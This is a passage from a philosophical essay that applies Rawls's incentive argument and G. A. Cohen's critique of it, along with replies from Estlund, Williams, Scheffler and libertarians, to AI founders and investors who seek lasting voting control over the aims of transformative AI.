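Mill himself wanted educated voters to have enough votes to protect themselves from the majority, but too few to pass laws for their own benefit. The captain's authority also depends on a shared destination, whereas people disagree deeply about what a transformative AI should be for. Knowing how to train models does not equip a company to settle that disagreement. Those with less power would have to find the arrangement acceptable, and the company cannot decide that for them.

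Rawls also valued self-government for more than its results. He thought that an equal voice strengthens people's sense of their own worth and their willingness to consider other people's interests. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) applies a related idea to AI. It argues that power over others raises objections from freedom, equality and collective self-determination, even when it is used well. To answer those objections, the power must serve good ends, be legitimate, and be used by people with proper authority. Even if step 1 of the incentive argument is true, it concerns only the ends.

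### Property-owning democracy

Many readers took Rawls to be defending capitalism with a generous welfare state. According to a review of the book *Property-Owning Democracy*, he corrected them in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* and again in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement*. He called their reading a misunderstanding that he had helped cause.

The system Rawls had in mind was a "property-owning democracy", in which businesses are privately owned but the law spreads capital and education widely from the start. He wanted ownership spread widely enough that no small group could dominate the economy and, through it, politics. Welfare-state capitalism lets wealth pile up and then redistributes some of the income, and it allows a small class "a near monopoly of the means of production", as Rawls wrote in the *Restatement* (quoted in the 2010 blog post *Property owning democracy*).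 He thought that a form of socialism with competitive markets and democratic rights might also satisfy his principles, and left the choice to each country's history and circumstances.

The usual promise in step 1 resembles the welfare state. The builders own the AI, and taxes, foreign aid or gifts pass some of the benefits to everyone else. Bostrom's galaxy owner, who gives away a tiny fraction of an immense fortune, is an extreme case. The recipients would be extremely rich, but they would depend on one person's generosity, and that person would still own nearly everything. The "universal basic capital" that Trammell and Ho discuss is closer to Rawls's ideal, especially if the shares carry votes. Bostrom's own proposal also moves toward that ideal by spreading ownership around the world, but its high-vote founder shares move it away.

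Rawls set his passage about entrepreneurs in a property-owning democracy, a society that has already spread capital widely and protected everyone's political influence. Entrepreneurs there have somewhat better prospects than labourers. The passage therefore gives much less support to founders who seek a permanent majority in an economy where a few companies own most of the leading AI systems.

A defender of builders' control could fairly object that no country is a property-owning democracy, and that the alternatives may be worse. Rawls accepted that in an unjust world people often have to choose the least unjust arrangement available, which may include measures that a just society would reject. For example, private control might be better than control by an authoritarian government. That would be a reason to tolerate private control while the danger of authoritarian control lasted, and to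 keep looking for something better.

### Where a company's authority becomes political

The reach of Rawls's allowance for incentives depends on what the builders would control. Rawls wrote that a legal system differs from the rules of a private association in its wide scope and its power to regulate other associations. The state also generally has the exclusive right to use the more extreme forms of coercion. These features come in degrees, and AI companies could acquire more of them over time.

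An executive who sets prices, hires engineers or decides to build a better coding model has ordinary business authority. Employees can resign and customers can go elsewhere. Rawls's second principle covers this kind of authority, and the incentive argument could justify giving it to builders if the facts support steps 1 and 2.

The rules a company writes about what a popular model will discuss and whom it will help are harder to classify. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) treats such private rule-making as public in its effects. A company can improve its procedures by publishing a "constitution" for its model, but the document still lacks a credible link to a particular political community. The paper recommends binding public law and ways for the people affected to contest the rules. Unlike someone subject to the criminal law, though, a user who dislikes one company's rules can usually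 switch to another company's model.

Whoever set the aims of an AI that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials could coerce people who had never agreed to use it and had no way to leave. Rawls did not write about AI, but it is hard to see why he would have treated coercive power more leniently because a company held it. Control over the aims of such a system looks like political power, which comes under equal liberty. If so, no increase in income for the worst off could justify giving that control to the builders.

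The best reply is that an AI company under effective law is still only a company. Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets without deciding which countries they attack. In the same way, a legislature could specify what an AI may do, courts could punish violations, and the builders could make the remaining choices without governing anyone. This seems broadly right about today's AI companies, and it saves much of the incentive argument as it applies to corporate control.

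But the law has to stay effective. *Digital Domination* notes that because these companies are multinational, states find it hard to hold people to account for interfering in their politics from abroad. A company that can sway elections can also influence the laws that are supposed to restrain it. A government that depended on one company's AI for defence and administration would be in a weak position to punish that company.

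The reply also limits what builders can ask for. If a legislature can overrule them, they do not have final control over the AI's aims, however many votes they hold in the company. Builders who accept that limit may still have a case under the difference principle. But if builders will not start work without power that no legislature can override, Rawls's order of priority gives everyone else a reason to refuse, even if refusing means a poorer future.

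## Cohen's critique, applied to AI builders

The builders claim a majority of votes in a company that stays under the law, and they base this claim on the difference principle and their refusal to work without the reward. Cohen examined this kind of refusal in his 1991 lectures. He accepted the difference principle and, for the sake of argument, the prediction that talented people would produce less if they were paid less. But he denied that these people could justify their own reward with a prediction that they themselves make true.

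### The kidnapper's argument

A family friend might argue that children should be with their parents, that this kidnapper will not return the child unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. This may be good advice. If the kidnapper makes the same argument to the parents, the premises are still true and the conclusion still follows, but he ought to be ashamed to make it, because he himself makes the second premise true.

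Cohen thought the case for the Lawson tax cut worked in the same way. "The talented rich will work less if the top rate goes back to 60 percent" sounds like a forecast when an economist says it, but a well-paid manager who says it to someone who can't afford to heat their home is stating an intention. The listener can ask why the manager would work less, since the manager would still be much richer than the listener after working just as hard at the higher rate. The manager can't reply that the inequality is necessary to help the poor, because the choices of people like the manager make it necessary.

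Cohen was criticizing the incentive argument, not claiming that high earners are as bad as kidnappers. He used three ideas to assess the argument. Most arguments for a policy predict how some people will behave under it. Cohen called a justification *comprehensive* only if that behaviour is itself justified. He checked this with the interpersonal test, which an argument passes only if it still justifies the policy when any member of society presents it to any other. He called people a *justificatory community* if they accept that they may ask one another for such justifications.

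A policy can fail the test and still be sensible. Harold Wilson's government shaped some economic policies around how the international bankers known as the gnomes of Zurich would probably react, and nobody expected the bankers to explain themselves to British voters. Cohen argued that the incentive argument treats a country's own high earners as similar outsiders, whose behaviour everyone else must plan around.

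Cohen left open how far a justificatory community should extend. If an American AI founder tells a farmer in Malawi to accept his control because everyone gains from it, he is already treating the farmer as someone to whom he should justify it, even if he says he owes the farmer no explanation.

The most obvious difference between a high earner and a kidnapper is that one high earner among millions has almost no effect on what the poor receive. Cohen answered by imagining a band of kidnappers so large that no single member could free the child by changing his mind. Each member, he said, would still have no excuse for saying "pay us". The political philosopher Chris Bertram was less sure. In *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009), he thought it isn't obviously wrong for people in a society of many millions to describe the effects of incentives as facts outside their control.

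Bertram's doubt is weaker when applied to AI. Few companies can build the most capable systems, and those companies have few founders, so a founder who predicts that "founders will refuse" is largely stating their own decision.

### Unable or unwilling

Cohen distinguished two readings of "necessary" in the difference principle. On the strict reading, an inequality is necessary only if the worst off would be worse off without it whatever anyone chose to do. The lax reading also counts an inequality as necessary if they would be worse off without it because of what talented people intend to do.

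Cohen imagined a doctor who could get £40,000 for a hospital post. About £15,000 would cover what the doctor strictly needs to do the job and make up for any special burdens. If the doctor won't take the post for less than £40,000, the other £25,000 is necessary only in the lax sense.

Cohen argued that people who sincerely accept the difference principle have to read it strictly. His later lecture, *Justice Incentives and Selfishness*, presents this as a dilemma. Either talented people believe that an inequality is unjust unless it is necessary to help the worst off, or they don't. If they don't, their society isn't just by Rawls's standard, which requires citizens to accept the principles of justice themselves. If they do, they can't explain why they hold out for more. An AI founder who cites Rawls faces the same dilemma.

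Some people may be unable to work as well for less pay. Cohen allowed that a driven executive might need expensive rest between working days, though he thought the executive could afford it even at 60 percent tax. He was more sceptical of the claim that people can't motivate themselves without the prospect of great wealth, and blamed any such inability on habit and a belief in entitlement. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected that people cannot summon some motives at will, and gave the example of a runner who needs competition to reach their fastest times. Cohen accepted the criticism and agreed that egalitarians still had to show what would motivate people in a more equal society.

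The claim of inability is more plausible for control than for money. A surgeon can operate without a fortune, but nobody can lead a research project without the authority to set priorities, hire people and stop work that is going badly. Some control is therefore necessary even on the strict reading. But needing this authority to build an AI doesn't explain why the same person should decide whom the AI serves once it works.

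Cohen also sorted talented people by how they rank their options. The table adapts his three cases to AI builders.

| Case | The builder's ranking, best first | How the builder would fare without control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Build with control; don't build; build without control | Still much better off than most people |
| Bluff | Build with control; build without control; don't build | Still much better off than most people |
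| Special burden | Build with control; don't build; build without control | Worse off than most people |

A bluffing builder would do the work without the reward, so the necessity premise is false. In the special burden case, Cohen had no objection to the reward, because extra pay for gruelling work makes people more equal overall. He thought such cases were uncommon among the highly paid, who tend to have more fulfilling jobs. Control would be a strange way to compensate a builder for long hours when money or a holiday would do. Cohen's criticism applies to the standard case.

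### An equal alternative

Another defence of unequal rewards starts from equality. Nobody deserves to be born with more talent, so the fair starting point is an equal division. But if an unequal division would make everyone better off, it seems irrational to insist on equality. Economists call a change that benefits some people and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. Brian Barry drew this argument from Rawls's work, and Cohen (1995) criticised it in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality* and again in his 2008 book, *Rescuing Justice and Equality*.

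In the earlier example, giving the builders a moderate share of the profits raises their income from 10 to 40 and that of the worst off from 10 to 25. Cohen pointed to a third possibility, in which the builders do the same work and everyone gets, say, 27. Everyone still gains, and the worst off gain more than they do when the builders get a share of the profits. Bertram's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (2)* (2009) explains that, for Cohen, no objective barrier prevents the equal outcome; talented people are just unwilling to make the extra effort on equal terms.

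Fisher and McClennen (2011), in *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, defend the Pareto argument against Cohen's charge that it is inconsistent. They note that it supports only the most equal of the outcomes in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, rather than every change from which all would gain. Once that outcome is available, they argue, it would be irrational to prefer the original equality.

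This is a good reason to leave the world in which everyone has 10, but it doesn't help the builders' case much. If everyone could have 27, and no one could then gain except at another's expense, 27 each would be the most equal outcome of the kind Fisher and McClennen describe. The unequal outcome is preferable only if the builders' refusal makes the equal one impossible, so the dispute again depends on whether "necessary" is read strictly or laxly.

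In the equal alternative for control, the same people would build the same AI, and a fair public procedure would settle its aims. Bertram raises the general worry that the equal starting point in such arguments may be as arbitrary as an unequal one. This worry is more serious for income than for control over everyone's future, because Rawls's principle of equal liberty already gives each person a claim to a say.

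In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), Cohen went further and rejected the difference principle as a basic principle of justice. According to a review of the book, he came to think that distributive justice is some kind of equality, and that an unequal change can be unjust even if everyone gains from it. But he also thought that such gains are often a good enough reason to accept the injustice.

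### What founders and staff could answer

When builders make the incentive argument for control to someone else, they say, "You would gain from this AI. We will not build it unless we control it. So you should give us control." Suppose they say this to a low-paid cleaner with almost no savings, who asks, "Why would you refuse to build it otherwise?"

A founder who replies "because I wouldn't be paid enough" has given a reason to want profit rights, not control. "Because I want to be in charge" is honest, but it is Cohen's standard case, since the founder would be far better off than the cleaner with or without control. Adding that the cleaner would do the same in the founder's place justifies nothing, even if it is true. Cohen suggested that a poor person could reply, "I hope I wouldn't." He compared this kind of remark to a slaveholder telling a slave that anyone born into the slaveholding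 class would have kept slaves too.

Unlike a high earner resisting a tax rise, the founder can answer, "Because I'm afraid of what anyone else would do with it." The comparison with a kidnapper fails here, because someone who would rather leave a dangerous system unbuilt than let a reckless owner control it isn't holding out for a reward, and the cleaner may well share the fear.

But a founder who gives this answer should accept any other arrangement that deals with the danger equally well, perhaps a board of financially disinterested trustees or a regulator with the power to halt the project. If the founder rejects every such arrangement without saying why it would be less safe, the cleaner can reasonably conclude that safety wasn't the main reason. The fear of misuse also doesn't explain why the founder should choose among uses that are all safe.

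A staff researcher can make the incentive argument more easily by saying that *the founders* won't build the AI unless they control it. This is a prediction about other people's behavior, which the researcher doesn't have to justify. Cohen noticed British academics doing something similar when they argued for higher pay. They said "academics will go abroad", although many were thinking of going themselves.

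So the cleaner should ask what the researcher would do if the founders lost control. A researcher who would stay does nothing to make the necessity premise true. One who would leave for a better salary wants money, which the founders' votes don't provide. One who would resign because the likely successors are reckless may have a good reason, but the cleaner can ask the same questions about it as about the founder's.

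### Extending the argument to investors

Cohen said he was "not going to address" the case for high returns on capital, so his critique needs an extra step before it applies to investors.

In his later lecture *Justice Incentives and Selfishness*, Cohen explained that the "talented" people in his argument need no special ability. They only have to be able to command high pay and to vary what they produce depending on their pay. An investor who can supply or withhold money is in much the same position.

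The rest of the critique comes from an example about hospitals in the 1991 lectures. Suppose a public hospital gives better care to patients who pay high fees and spends some of the money on improving care for everyone. Poorer patients gain, but only because some people were already rich enough to pay the fees, and nobody has shown that this earlier inequality benefits the poor. Likewise, a rich investor's money helps the cleaner only because the investor already has a fortune. If people owned capital more equally, or if the state raised the money through taxes, the project would depend less on the investor's consent. An investor who makes the incentive argument therefore has to justify the refusal and the inequality that makes it matter.

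When extended to AI builders, Cohen's critique applies only to what investors demand beyond fair compensation for risk. An investor who stakes 100 on a project with a 50% chance of success needs a payout of 200 just to break even on average. That payout looks like a large reward if the project succeeds, but it compensates for the chance of losing everything, much as extra pay compensates for a special burden.

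Investors may answer that they could earn more elsewhere. The academics who can emigrate are in the same position, and a better offer abroad doesn't settle whether they should take it. Bertram admitted he was not entirely sure whether such academics do wrong by demanding higher pay to stay.

They may also say that competition forces them to seek the highest return. Christiano (2010), in *The Uneasy Relationship Between Democracy and Capital*, argues that private firms should cooperate with the aims of a democratic assembly even at some cost in profit, and that obeying the law isn't always enough. He adds that owners who claim they have no choice but to maximise profit seem to be assuming perfectly competitive markets. Frontier AI, with a few developers and some very large investors, is far from perfectly competitive. Investors also can't escape responsibility by pointing out that each of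 them is only one of many. Barry (2003), in *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, argues that capitalists collectively have power over government, and Cohen's example of a band of kidnappers shows why acting as a group is no excuse.

The extension therefore seems sound for a rich investor, though it depends on a view about existing wealth that many investors would reject. If they reply that they are entitled to their fortunes, they are relying on more than the incentive argument.

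A venture investor could tell the cleaner, "I'd refuse to invest because the managers might waste my money or keep it for themselves." This is a fair reason to want protection through votes or audits, but the investor would still have to explain any demand to decide what the AI is for.

A pension fund manager can give a better answer than the venture investor, because the money isn't the manager's and the manager has a duty to the people who saved it. Some of those savers may be no richer than the cleaner, so the point about earlier inequality has little force against them. The manager is also closer to being unable to accept worse terms than to being unwilling. But the duty is to get savers a good return at a reasonable risk. That can justify profit rights and some protection for them, but it gives the manager no reason to reject a good investment because someone else will set the AI's values.

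### When the reward is power over the listener

Nearly all of Cohen's examples concern pay, but one concerns power. When he gave the lectures in May 1991, Lithuania was trying to leave the Soviet Union. He imagined generals in Moscow telling the Lithuanian leaders that bloodshed is bad, that if they persist the army will intervene and there will be bloodshed, and that they should therefore give up. The Lithuanians could answer in the same form that they will persist even if the army intervenes, so the generals should stay at home to avoid bloodshed.

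Each side can ask the other to justify its intention, so the interpersonal test works for power as well as for pay. But deciding which side has the better answer requires a view about who has the right to govern Lithuania, and Cohen's work offers little help with such questions. The review of *Rescuing Justice and Equality* found virtually no discussion of political justice in the book, and said that Cohen seemed to endorse the Marxist hope that the state could wither away if people lived by the right principles.

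Cohen's remedy for unequal pay was an *ethos*, a shared habit of not taking all one could get. A founder with such an ethos might accept a modest salary and use control of an AI generously. But the cleaner would still have no way to overrule the founder when they disagreed. As the reviewer points out, people with deep disagreements need institutions to resolve them.

In the tax case, the government decides how to spend the revenue, so the poor don't have to rely on the generosity of the rich. When builders who would control an AI's aims tell the cleaner "you would gain from this AI", they are making a promise, and to receive it the cleaner would have to give up the means of enforcing it.

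A closer parallel might be a kidnapper who demands permanent control of the household instead of a ransom. The parents would have to ask what he might do with that power next year, and whether they could ever get him to leave.

### Why it may still be right to pay

Cohen accepted that paying incentives can be the right policy, just as parents are often right to pay a kidnapper. He thought it would be reckless to abolish inequalities that the poor depend on, even if they depend on them only because the rich refuse to work for less. The Soviet politician Nikolai Bukharin told the richer peasants to enrich themselves, and Cohen said he would have given the same advice without supposing that justice required it. On this view, the lax difference principle is a way to limit the damage from other people's injustice.

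John Holbo's *“Rescuing Justice and Equality” vs. Rescuing Wall Street* (2009) applied the idea to the bank bailouts of the financial crisis. He argued that even if bankers had never planned to make themselves too big to fail, the public might have to rescue them because ordinary people would otherwise suffer. That would make a bailout prudent without making the bankers' position just.

The cleaner could reason in the same way. If an AI would cure diseases decades sooner, voting to accept the founder's terms might be sensible even if they were unjust. The public would then also have reason to grant as little control as the founder would accept, to look for other builders, and to take the control back as soon as it was safe. It would have much less reason to do any of this if the terms were fully just.

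Refusing could be reasonable too. Cohen noted that low-paid strikers often hold out longer than any likely pay rise would justify, because they care about their self-respect and don't want to go along with something unfair. He thought that when less is at stake than a child's life, people might rather give up a gain than give in to an unjust demand. But strikers bear much of the loss from a strike themselves, whereas if the public turned down a life-saving AI, much of the harm would fall on sick people who might have wanted to accept.

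The case for meeting the builders' demand is weaker when they demand permanent control. Parents who pay a ransom expect to get their child back and never deal with the kidnapper again. But a public that gives builders permanent control over an AI's aims has to keep relying on them for the benefits, and may be unable to respond if the builders withhold those benefits. Granting control that the public could later take back would be much safer. If the builders refused revocable control, the benefits would have to be great enough to justify the risk that the builders would later withhold them.

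## Replies to Cohen, tested on control

Most of the philosophers who answered Cohen were defending high pay for doctors, executives and other talented people. An AI founder who wants voting control can use the same arguments, but some fail when the reward is power over other people, and a few count against the founder.

### Institutions and personal choices

Rawls applied his principles to the basic structure of society, meaning its main institutions and how they fit together. On this view, a just government sets taxes and other rules so that inequalities benefit the worst off, as the difference principle requires. A surgeon who obeys those rules may then take the best salary on offer, because the principle doesn't apply to her personal choices.

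Cohen answered with a dilemma in "Where the Action Is" (1997). Rawls had said that the basic structure matters because it affects people's lives profoundly. But custom can too, for example by leaving wives with most of the housework in a country whose laws treat both spouses alike. Cohen argued that if the basic structure includes families and markets, justice must apply to the everyday choices that make them what they are, and if it includes only what the law enforces, Rawls has left out things that matter just as much.

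Rawls's defenders reply that he had a better reason for focusing on institutions, which is that good behavior by individuals isn't enough to keep a society just. In his example of inheritance, every parent may act fairly, and their bequests may still concentrate wealth over several generations. No parent could estimate the effect of everyone's bequests and adjust their own, but a government can tax inheritance. His defenders add that the difference principle compares people's lifetime prospects in different social positions, not their pay on a particular day. A trained surgeon could work for less tomorrow, but might never have trained if surgeons had always earned less.

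Much of this helps an AI founder who seeks ordinary business authority, who can say that the law permits shares with extra votes and that anyone who objects should try to change the law. The point about training is weaker. High salaries may draw students into machine learning, but few can have chosen the subject hoping to hold a majority of the votes at a leading AI company. The point about inheritance is also weaker, because a founder who negotiates permanent control of one of a handful of companies can foresee the main effect quite well, since that effect is the reason for negotiating.

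The reply that justice is a matter for institutions fails for control over the aims of an AI that does the work of government, because whoever had that control would be running an institution. Estlund (1998), in *Liberalism, Equality, and Fraternity in Cohen's Critique of Rawls*, distinguished acting *within* the basic structure from acting *on* it. Citizens who act on it should shape it to satisfy Rawls's principles, and Estlund agreed with Cohen that people often do both at once. A surgeon who negotiates a salary hardly changes the structure, but someone who decides how an AI will advise judges, assess welfare claims or direct the police changes it a great deal, much as a legislator does.

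A more recent defence relies on reciprocity. *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019) argues that some duties of justice bind people only if others do their part. It concludes that talented people who accept market wages are not guilty of the kind of exploitation that is wrong whatever anyone else does. A founder could similarly offer to give up control if rival founders do the same. This is reasonable, since a careful founder who gave up control alone might leave the decisions to someone worse. But a founder who makes this offer ought to support a rule that binds all of them. The paper also accepts that some duties are unconditional because people owe them to third parties as well. A founder may owe such a duty to the public that would live under the AI, which has not failed to do its part even if rival founders have.

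### Rules that nobody can check

In 1998 the philosopher Andrew Williams argued that Cohen's demands on individuals could not be rules of justice because they were not public enough. For Williams, a rule is public when everyone can know that it applies to them, what it requires in particular cases, and how far others are obeying it. An income tax meets these conditions fairly well, but a duty to accept no more pay than one strictly needs does not. To tell whether a doctor was obeying that duty, other people would have to know how tiring she finds the work, what other jobs she could do, and how much weight she may give her own interests.

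Cohen replied in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* that people can share a demand of justice even if they can't measure compliance exactly. His example was wartime Britain, where people expected one another to "do their bit". Nobody could say precisely how much each person's bit was, but people could still recognise a shirker. Cohen seems right about what conscience can require, but Williams may still have a point about trust, since people may stop making sacrifices if they can't see whether others are making them.

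Control is much easier to check, however that dispute about pay turns out. Anthropic's prospectus, for instance, lists the votes that each class of share carries. Suppose a rule said that no founder of a leading AI company may hold more than a quarter of the votes, or keep extra votes for longer than five years. Everyone could know whom the rule covered, what it required and who was breaking it, without examining a founder's motives. The rule might be bad for other reasons, but Williams's objection doesn't apply to it.

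Some forms of control would be harder to see. A founder whose best researchers would follow them to another company has power that doesn't appear in the share register. A developer might also secretly train a model to favour particular people, which outsiders could find very hard to detect.

The publicity requirement, however, counts against the builders where control is hard to check. Step 1 of the incentive argument rests on their promise to use the AI for everyone's benefit. Nobody has agreed exactly what this promise requires, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the builders are keeping it. Williams thought this sort of private commitment was unfit to be a rule of justice. If he was right, a founder's good intentions can't make the founder's control just, even if they are sincere.

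### Favouring oneself

Samuel Scheffler, who had also challenged Cohen about motivation, argued in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) that people have a *personal prerogative* to give their own interests extra weight, so morality does not require them to do whatever is best overall. In a simplified version, you may choose what suits you as long as other people's loss is no more than *M* times what you would otherwise have to sacrifice. If *M* is 5, a doctor who would lose 10 units of wellbeing by moving to a remote town may stay where she is, provided the townspeople lose no more than 50.

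Cohen did not reject the prerogative, but he thought a modest right to pursue one's own interests was unlikely to justify Britain's contrast of "luxury and want". He also argued that the prerogative doesn't match the lax difference principle, under which governments let talented people bargain for what they can get and then tax them for the benefit of the worst off. The tax that does most for the worst off might take more or less from a doctor than a fair compromise with self-interest would. If it takes less, the doctor can't use the prerogative to defend keeping the difference.

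Estlund objected that Cohen had chosen the wrong comparison and should have asked how much inequality the prerogative would allow in a society that already satisfied the difference principle, where the gaps between people might be much smaller than in Britain in 1991. The objection is fair, and Cohen's concession probably does allow some incentive payments after all. How many depends on the multiplier, and no one has a good way to determine what it should be.

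Even a generous multiplier does little to justify a founder's control over an AI's aims. Suppose the final say is worth 1,000 units to a founder, a hundred times what the doctor would lose by moving. If *M* is 5, the founder may keep it only if everyone else loses no more than 5,000 units in total. Shared among eight billion people, that is less than a millionth of a unit each. Anyone who cares even slightly about having a say over a technology that will shape their life loses more than that.

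The prerogative has to be measured against what the founder could have done instead, which includes building the same AI and leaving its aims to a fair public procedure. A founder therefore can't show that these people lose nothing just by pointing out that the AI makes them better off.

The prerogative is also a permission to withhold one's own time and effort. A founder may go sailing and never build an AI, but this does not create a right to whatever the founder would accept in exchange for building one. Likewise, the doctor may refuse to move to the remote town, but her right to stay at home gives her no claim to be the town's magistrate, even if she says she will move only on that condition.

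### Motives that are not selfish

The prerogative does more to justify founders' demands for control if they want it for someone else's sake. Estlund agreed with Cohen that a just society would need a shared ethos that condemned greed, but he expected people with that ethos to demand unequal pay surprisingly often. He argued that if justice leaves some room for selfishness, it must leave at least as much for better motives. People may favour those they love. They may have duties that outweigh the claims of the worst off. For example, someone who has carelessly driven over a rich neighbour's prize garden owes it to the neighbour to repair the damage. People may also pursue purposes that are morally important without being duties.

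Estlund's main example is Paul, who earns about $30,000 a year running a small restaurant and enjoys it. His brother Peter runs their home, finds the work burdensome and wants to be a musician. Paul dreams of being a doctor in a poor area and would happily do it for about $30,000 if he had only himself to think about. But he thinks it would be unfair to pursue an even better life for himself while Peter's hopes go unfulfilled, so he won't become a doctor for less than $100,000 a year, the amount needed to pay for both their plans.

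The poor area gets its doctor only if Paul becomes much richer than his patients. That makes the inequality necessary in Cohen's lax sense, yet Paul is hardly greedy. Estlund also gives several shorter cases, including Mary, who wants to send her children to college, and Carl, who wants to keep his aging mother in her own home. Cohen could appeal to fraternity and insist that all of them put the worst off first, but Paul would then have to neglect his own brother.

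Some founders say they want control in order to keep AI safe, and Estlund's argument works better for them than for Paul. Paul needs the money for something unrelated to medicine, but a founder who fears that others would misuse an AI needs a say over that AI. If the fear is well founded, the founder's caution benefits the worst off.

But Paul's reason also limits how much he can ask for. He asks for $100,000 because that is what it would cost for both brothers to do what they want. If he asked for $300,000, Peter's music would no longer explain the request. Similarly, a fear of misuse can justify a say over decisions where misuse is a danger, such as whether to release a model, who may use it for military purposes and how to protect it from theft. It can't justify a founder keeping the extra votes after the danger has passed, or leaving them to their children.

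Sincere founders can also disagree with one another. Paul's salary doesn't prevent Carl from paying for his mother's care. But if the founders of three companies each believe that only they can be trusted with transformative AI, at most one of them can have the final say. All three may be equally sincere, so someone else has to decide between them.

Estlund did not think a good motive made the resulting arrangement just. He wrote that departures from Rawls's two principles are never just, even when people cause them by using a genuine prerogative, and that institutions should be set up to satisfy the principles anyway. He also suspected that the demand for equal political influence might limit economic inequality more strictly than the difference principle does. He noted that the owner of a television station can crowd out the speech of people with less money. The owner of a widely used AI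 could do so far more effectively. A founder can therefore be excused for wanting control under Estlund's argument, but others still have a reason not to grant it if they accept his view of political equality.

### Freedom to choose a job

Other critics accuse Cohen of threatening people's freedom to choose their work. Lang (2016), in *Rawlsian Incentives and the Freedom Objection*, discusses Cohen's own example of a woman called Sarah, who ranks three options:

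1. Working as a doctor for £50,000 a year.
2. Working as a gardener for £20,000.
3. Working as a doctor for £20,000.

In the example, £20,000 is the equal salary, and Sarah would not be miserable in any of these jobs. Other people gain much more from her work as a doctor than from her gardening, even if they have to pay her £50,000, but paying her that much creates an inequality. If she gardens, everyone misses out on a benefit. If she works as a doctor for £20,000, both equality and the general benefit are preserved, but she likes this option least, and forcing her to take it would violate her freedom.

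In Cohen's "ethical solution", Sarah freely chooses to be a doctor for £20,000 because she thinks it is right. He denied that moral duties make people unfree in any worrying sense. Nobody complains that the moral ban on murder restricts their freedom, he argued, so they should not complain about a moral ban on profiting from their talents either.

Lang replies that the comparison assumes what Cohen has to prove. People agree that murder is wrong, but they still disagree about whether justice requires Sarah to take the job, and the restriction on her freedom is a good reason to doubt that it does. His example is a supposed moral ban on sex before marriage. Such a ban is implausible partly because it would restrict people's lives so much, even if everyone who accepted it obeyed voluntarily.

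Casal (2013), in *Occupational Choice and the Egalitarian Ethos*, draws on Joseph Raz to develop a related worry about Cohen's ethos, under which people would do useful jobs they'd rather not take, and wouldn't ask for extra pay. Casal argues that this threatens people's autonomy at work even if it leaves their legal freedom intact, and proposes a revised ethos that would respect that autonomy. Mackay (2015), in *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice*, returns to Cohen's interpersonal test. He argues that citizens of a Rawlsian society can justify a wide range of incentive inequalities to one another, because they have a right to choose their occupations and may use it to act on many different values and preferences. Cohen died in 2009, so he never answered these papers.

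Together these replies make a strong case for Sarah, and the same case frees AI builders from any duty to work. A talented engineer who would rather be a gardener is free to become one. The argument is especially useful to staff, who can refuse to work for leaders they distrust without having to prove that the leaders are reckless.

A right to refuse work is not enough to support the incentive argument for control. If Sarah's refusal is legitimate, others have little reason not to pay her the £50,000, because they give up only money and gain more than they pay. But giving a founder the final say over a powerful AI would take away some of other people's political liberty. Cohen's critics use Rawls's order of priority to put Sarah's freedom ahead of the difference principle, and the same order also protects political liberty.

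Freedom of occupation also doesn't guarantee that a particular job will exist. A lawyer has the right to refuse to become a judge unless her decisions can't be appealed, but the country has the right to keep its appeal courts and appoint someone else. If no one else were capable, keeping the courts might leave the country worse off, but it wouldn't deny the lawyer any freedom she had a claim to. Similarly, a society may decide not to offer the job of heading an AI company with final authority over what the AI is for.

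### Offers and demands

*Incentives, Offers, and Community* (2017) distinguishes incentives that people demand from those a community offers without being asked, as when a town advertises a high salary to attract a doctor. The paper argues that such offers promote Rawls's ideal of society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage, and that Cohen failed to distinguish them from demands.

This is a good reply for pay, although the difference may be smaller than it looks. The town presumably chose the salary because it expected doctors to turn down a lower one. If so, Cohen could still ask those doctors why they would turn it down.

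Founders who want control have mostly set their own terms rather than responded to an offer. Musk told Tesla's shareholders what share of the votes he wanted and what he would do without it. Investors who buy shares in a company whose founders already hold most of the votes, as Anthropic's investors did, accept the founders' terms. Their acceptance can make control of the company fair between founders and investors, but it can't make control over the rest of the public fair, because shareholders have no authority over the public to give away.

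A government could make a real offer of control on the public's behalf, as governments have long done for inventors through patents. A patent lets an inventor stop others from making or selling an invention, usually for up to twenty years, in return for publishing how it works. The state announces the terms in advance and offers them to everyone, and the control ends on a known date. A similar offer might give AI builders a few years of protected authority over their companies, in return for inspections and a duty to publish their safety methods. It would be easier to defend than founders' shares that never expire, because the public would have chosen the terms and could offer different ones to the next builder.

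But some rewards would be wrong even for a legislature to offer. Rawls's ban on trading liberty for wealth would still apply, and a majority that gave a founder permanent power would be giving away the liberties of the minority and of people not yet born, as well as its own.

### The libertarian reply

The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson wrote about incentives in Rawls's theory in the 1970s, before Cohen's lectures, and Cohen later quoted him. Narveson's *Cohen on Rawls on Incentives and Equality* (2012) objects to Cohen from different principles of justice. Libertarians hold that people own themselves and their labour, and may sell their labour on any terms that others freely accept. On this view, a surgeon who refuses to operate for less than £50,000 takes nothing from anyone, whereas a kidnapper has taken a child. The surgeon also has no inequality to justify if equality was never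 the fair starting point.

Cohen observed that claims of desert or entitlement, unlike the personal prerogative, set no limit to the inequality they might justify. His criticism covers only an incentive argument that makes no appeal to such claims, so it does not apply to a consistent libertarian. But the libertarian also gives up the incentive argument, because on this view the builder may keep the AI even if nobody else gains from it.

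The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily obtained materials wrongs no one by refusing to sell it except on his own terms, because other people can still get the same materials and are no worse off than before. He contrasted the researcher with someone who takes over the only water hole in a desert and charges whatever he likes. An AI company resembles the researcher as long as others can build systems of their own. If it used its lead to stop them, or bought up most of the chips they would need, it would start to resemble the owner of the water hole.

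A builder also needs a clean title to the AI. Developers train their models on text and images made by millions of other people, often without asking them. Libertarians disagree about whether anyone can own published writing. Those who believe in such ownership can't readily treat a model as the product of its builders' labour alone.

Even a perfect title to the AI would give its builders no rights over other people. A man who owns a gun may refuse to lend or sell it, but he may not use it to give his neighbours orders. Libertarian principles therefore support a builder who wants to run a company, choose its customers and refuse some uses of its product, but not one who wants to use an AI to govern people without their consent, which libertarians should oppose more strongly than most people.

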